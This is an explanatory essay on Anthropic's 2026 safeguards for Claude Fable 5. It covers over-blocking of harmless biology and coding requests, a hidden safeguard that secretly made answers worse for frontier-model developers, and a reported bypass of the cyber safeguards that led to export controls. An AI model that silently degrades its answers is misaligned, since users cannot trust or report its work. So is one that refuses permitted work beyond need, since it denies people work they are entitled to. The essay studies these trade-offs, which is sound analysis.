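Most of the people a safeguard blocks have done nothing wrong. Security staff, biologists and programmers send requests that look just like an attacker's, so a developer that wants to stop nearly every attacker also has to block some legitimate users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose to block far more than it thought was dangerous, and it has moved the blocking line several times since.

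### Why the text isn't enough

A capability is dual-use if it can serve both good and harmful purposes. A bank's security team may ask a model to find weak points in the bank's login software so the team can fix them, and a thief may make the same request about the same software. In biology, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives another example, the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash.

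Suppose 1,000 people send a chatbot the same request for code that exploits a known flaw, and one of them is a criminal. A classifier that has only the text, however large it is, gives all 1,000 requests the same score, so it blocks everyone or no one. Users can explain why they are asking, but the criminal can copy the explanation. Reading the whole conversation helps only if the criminal reveals their intent somewhere in it, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

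Where to draw the line then depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a request like this one is harmful, *H* the damage from answering a harmful request, and *c* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking does less damage than answering when

*p* · *H* > (1 − *p*) · *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*c* + *H*)

In the example, *p* is 0.1%. If *H* is 500 times *c*, the developer should block only when *p* is above 0.2%, so all 1,000 people get their code. If *H* is 5,000 times *c*, the threshold is 0.02%, so the developer should block all 1,000 requests, including those of 999 honest people, because of one criminal. Nobody can measure *H* precisely for a cyberattack or an engineered virus, so two people who agree on every fact about a classifier can still disagree about where to set its threshold.

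### What share of blocked exchanges is harmful?

Harmful requests are so rare that even an accurate safeguard blocks mostly harmless ones. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful. Its safeguard catches 95 of those and flags 0.05% of all traffic, the same rate as Anthropic's probe-based system in its December 2025 trial. That is 5,000 flagged exchanges, of which 4,905 are harmless.

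| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,905 | 9,994,995 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 5,000 | 9,995,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,000 blocked exchanges, or 1.9%, are harmful. For half of the blocked exchanges to be harmful, the system would have to catch the same 95 while blocking only 190 in total, or 0.0019% of the traffic.

A typical user runs into a mistaken block only about once in 2,000 exchanges. The system makes about 52 mistaken blocks for each harmful exchange it stops, so it is worth having if a harmful exchange does more than 52 times the damage of a mistaken block. That is easily true of help with a nerve agent, but not of help with a rude email. But mistaken blocks fall mostly on people whose work resembles the restricted subject, and some of them may find the model useless.

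### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards on Mythos 5 and released it only to the partners in Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that defend critical software. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival model).

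When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the app tells the user about the switch. When the flagged request comes from a company's own software connected to Fable 5, Anthropic blocks it by default and returns the category of the reason. The company can either write its own retry procedure or switch on automatic fallback. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* tells developers to plan for refusals, fallback and new billing rules.

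Fallback changes both *c* and *H* in the formula. A wrongly blocked user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, so *c* is only the difference in quality between that model and Fable 5. *H* is only the harm that Fable 5 makes possible and Opus 4.8 doesn't. A mistaken block therefore hurts the user much less than a refusal would, as long as Opus 4.8 is good enough for their task.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, reports that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many exchanges. For example, if a session has 20 exchanges and the classifiers flag each with an independent probability of 0.25%, about 5% of sessions (1 − 0.9975²⁰) would have at least one fallback.

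The average also hides large differences between users. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. If 3% of sessions were about those subjects and all of them fell back, the overall figure could stay under 5% while biologists hardly ever got an answer from Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports a 100% fallback rate on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark. The safeguards also made it harder for outsiders to check the model. Several independent testers reported that they couldn't fully evaluate it because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Others withheld their private test questions because of the 30-day data retention.

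Anthropic conceded in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) that it might block some harmless requests at first, but argued that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that researchers objected. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, was more forgiving of these particular filters in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He found them sensitive and potentially frustrating, but thought Anthropic was within its rights and at least consistent.

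### Nineteen days without the model

Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models after learning of the report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the Glasswing partners who were using Mythos 5 for defense.

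Anthropic argued that the bypass had given nobody anything new. It found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. It described the blocked behavior as a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work.

The comparison is convincing for the vulnerabilities in the report but is weaker evidence about others. A test on easy flaws can't show whether the same technique would have worked on a flaw that only Fable 5 can find, which is the important question. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capability unique to its Mythos-class models.

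The government evidently considered the bypass serious enough to issue an order with immediate effect. It then allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by June 30. If the government's own testers thought as highly of the old safeguards as Anthropic reports, the government seems to have acted more out of uncertainty about what the bypass meant than because of a known weakness.

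Before Fable 5 returned on July 1, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure covers only the reported technique, not jailbreaks in general. The tradeoff is that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

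A blocked request still goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities, so for the flaws in Amazon's report, the new classifier may have made little difference to what an attacker could learn. It adds real protection only if the technique would also have worked on harder flaws, a possibility that Anthropic plays down in its account, but it inconveniences ordinary programmers in either case.

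### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Many of these mistaken blocks are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests it believes are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls this band of blocked requests the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, clearly dangerous requests score at least 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5. An attacker finds a phrasing that lowers every score by 0.2. Requests that used to score between 0.5 and 0.7 now get through, but the dangerous ones still score at least 0.6, so the system still blocks them. A phrasing that lowers scores by 0.4 would let some dangerous requests through as well. The developer could stop those by lowering the threshold to 0.4, but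 the system would then also block harmless requests that score between 0.4 and 0.5.

Anthropic classes the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, as minor, meaning that they get into the margin or slightly beyond it. This description is reasonable, but the suspension showed the drawback of a wide margin. To an outsider, any request that gets past a block looks like a failure of the safeguards, so the more harmless behavior a developer blocks, the more such "failures" people can find and report. A government that hears of one can't easily tell whether it matters.

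### Four kinds of cyber request

After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data out of a network | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorized break-ins), writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
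| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analyzing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Even the prohibited category is partly dual-use. Defenders regularly practice evading antivirus software, for example, to test whether their defenses would detect an intruder. Anthropic blocks such requests because answering them would help attackers far more than defenders. For high-risk dual use, it says that legitimate and harmful work differ in who is doing the work and with what authorization.

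The rule for finding vulnerabilities depends on what other companies' models can do. If many available models could find a flaw, Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find it too, so that somebody fixes it. If only Fable 5 could find it, Anthropic wants to keep the flaw from attackers. The policy makes sense, but it is hard for a classifier to apply, because "Check this code for security problems" is the same request whether the code contains an easy flaw, a very difficult one or none at all, and nobody knows which until the model has examined the code.

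Anthropic relaxed the rule in September. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, the next version is allowed to search for vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits. Requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and searches of compiled programs (those without readable source code) still go to an Opus model. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards.

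Some of that reduction comes from allowing what the old rule blocked, and the figure doesn't show how much comes from a better classifier. This matters for judging progress because a developer can always cut false positives by permitting more. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's because it kept a wide margin for the new model, which is better at hacking.

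### Rating a jailbreak's severity

Anthropic also learned from the suspension that companies and governments had no shared way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. It is drafting one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale described earlier, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from informational (0) through low, medium and high to critical (4), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

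The four axes are capability gain (beyond existing tools), breadth (or universality), ease of weaponization and discoverability. If the jailbroken model lists many supposed flaws and only an expert can pick out the real ones, the capability gain is lower. The last two axes concern skill with language models, not skill at hacking, so a jailbreak that only a specialist in prompting could find or use can score low on both even if it is very useful to hackers.

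Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before it became public would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak producing the same output would score 0.

According to Anthropic, Amazon's bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, so it would presumably score 0 as well. An agreed scale might then have prevented the suspension, but only if the government had accepted Anthropic's choice of comparison models. Developers have an interest in a low score, so it would help if someone else made the comparison.

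The scale measures capability gain relative to existing tools. If several companies release powerful models with weak safeguards, jailbreaking any one of them adds less capability and so scores lower, even though attackers as a group have become more dangerous. The scale is a good guide to how urgently one company should fix one jailbreak, but it doesn't measure overall risk.

### Opening up biology

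Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked a narrow set of requests about biological weapons and were trained to let ordinary biology through. For Fable 5, the company was no longer certain this was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy. They did better than specialized protein models, without any training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but found the judgment much less clear than for earlier models.

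Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all of biology blocked, including questions about blood tests and homework. Over the following weeks, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe the permitted uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. On August 7, it reported that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its testing.

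The update mostly helped patients, students and clinicians. Fable 5 still sent virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to another model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* likewise limited biologists and chemists to Opus models. Anthropic says the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, which leaves open whether it misses more than the old one.

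How much researchers lose depends on how good the substitute is. Anthropic's protein designers reported that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold, so working without it could be a serious disadvantage. But the gap may be closing. In a protein-design test that Anthropic published with its November models, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. If the two were that close throughout biology, researchers restricted to Opus would lose little, but the restriction would also do little to hold back an attacker who could get past Opus's own safeguards.

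### Should users know when a safeguard acts?

Fable 5 also launched with a fourth safeguard, which the announcement left out. It applied to people building frontier language models, such as those working on software that trains a model across thousands of processors. The original system card, which Interconnects quotes, said users would not see this safeguard. Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic could do this by changing the prompt, steering the model's activations or adding small sets of extra weights.

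Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable 5 might speed up other developers who would build equally risky models with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models, but a technical barrier would also affect those who ignored the terms.

Lambert objected most to the secrecy. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned AI". He also thought the measure served Anthropic's competitive position more than safety, and asked why the company didn't use a visible classifier, as it did for biology. He could no longer trust the best available model in his own field.

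*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that two days after the launch, Anthropic apologized and said flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to be robust against attackers who probe it, whereas a hidden one was quicker to release because it can be narrower, with very few false positives. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether, and Lambert wrote that the reversal didn't fully restore trust.

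Secrecy makes some sense because attackers can learn from a visible block, as they did when Anthropic tried blocking with self-assessment. It is much harder to tell whether a safeguard caused a slightly worse answer.

But honest users can't tell when a hidden safeguard has affected them either. If it affects one request in 1,000, the people who sent the other 999 can't know that theirs weren't affected, so anyone working near the restricted subject has to wonder whether a disappointing result comes from the idea, the model or the safeguard. A researcher might abandon a good experiment as a result. People also can't report a mistaken block that they never see, so the developer loses the complaints it needs to correct the classifier, and outsiders can't tell if the restriction spreads to other subjects.

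Keeping a safeguard secret is more defensible when the safeguard doesn't change the answer. Claude's self-assessments, for instance, are hidden from the user but don't make the answer worse. A developer can also tell users that a block occurred while withholding the details that help attackers most, such as the threshold or the wording that triggered it. Disclosing blocks still lets attackers learn something from each attempt, so the classifier has to be stronger and probably broader to compensate. That is a real drawback, but it seems smaller than having users doubt every answer.

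### Checking who is asking

The 1,000 identical requests for exploit code also show why trusted access helps. Suppose 800 of the 999 honest people pass a check on their identity and employer, and only one in 100,000 people who pass such a check is a criminal. With *H* at 5,000 times *c*, the developer should block requests with a *p* above 0.02%. The verified group's *p* is far lower, at 0.001%, so its members get their code. The unverified group now has 199 honest people and one criminal, which raises its *p* from 0.1% to 0.5% and strengthens the case for blocking it. Verification therefore helps those who pass but can lead to stricter blocking for everyone else.

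Anthropic has two programs that vet users in this way. The Cyber Verification Program first relaxed the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models for teams working on systems they are authorized to protect. In August, Anthropic announced plans to add Mythos in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, offers Mythos models with safeguards suited to research and development and keeps unrelated safeguards on. Anthropic had enrolled its first participants by August. In November 2026, these programs were the way to get Mythos 5.2, and by default its users had to accept 30 days of data retention.

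A genuine professional can still have a harmful purpose. In September, CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Vetting therefore can't replace monitoring, even when it confirms that an applicant is a biologist.

Verification also excludes people who would use the model well but can't easily prove it, such as students, hobbyist bug hunters and researchers without a recognized institution. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of US organizations could use it, although Anthropic was discussing wider access with the government. A security team at a hospital in another country could be as trustworthy as an American one and still have to use a weaker model for defense.

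OpenAI has made a similar choice. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes its trusted-access program and argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Cybersecurity firms used to get their advantage from talent, data and infrastructure, but now a rejected application could put a firm at a commercial disadvantage. This is a good reason for AI companies to publish their criteria and let applicants appeal.

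Google faced a similar trade-off with its cyber-misuse probes for Gemini. Its researchers accepted missing a few attacks in long prompts to avoid flagging most harmless long prompts.
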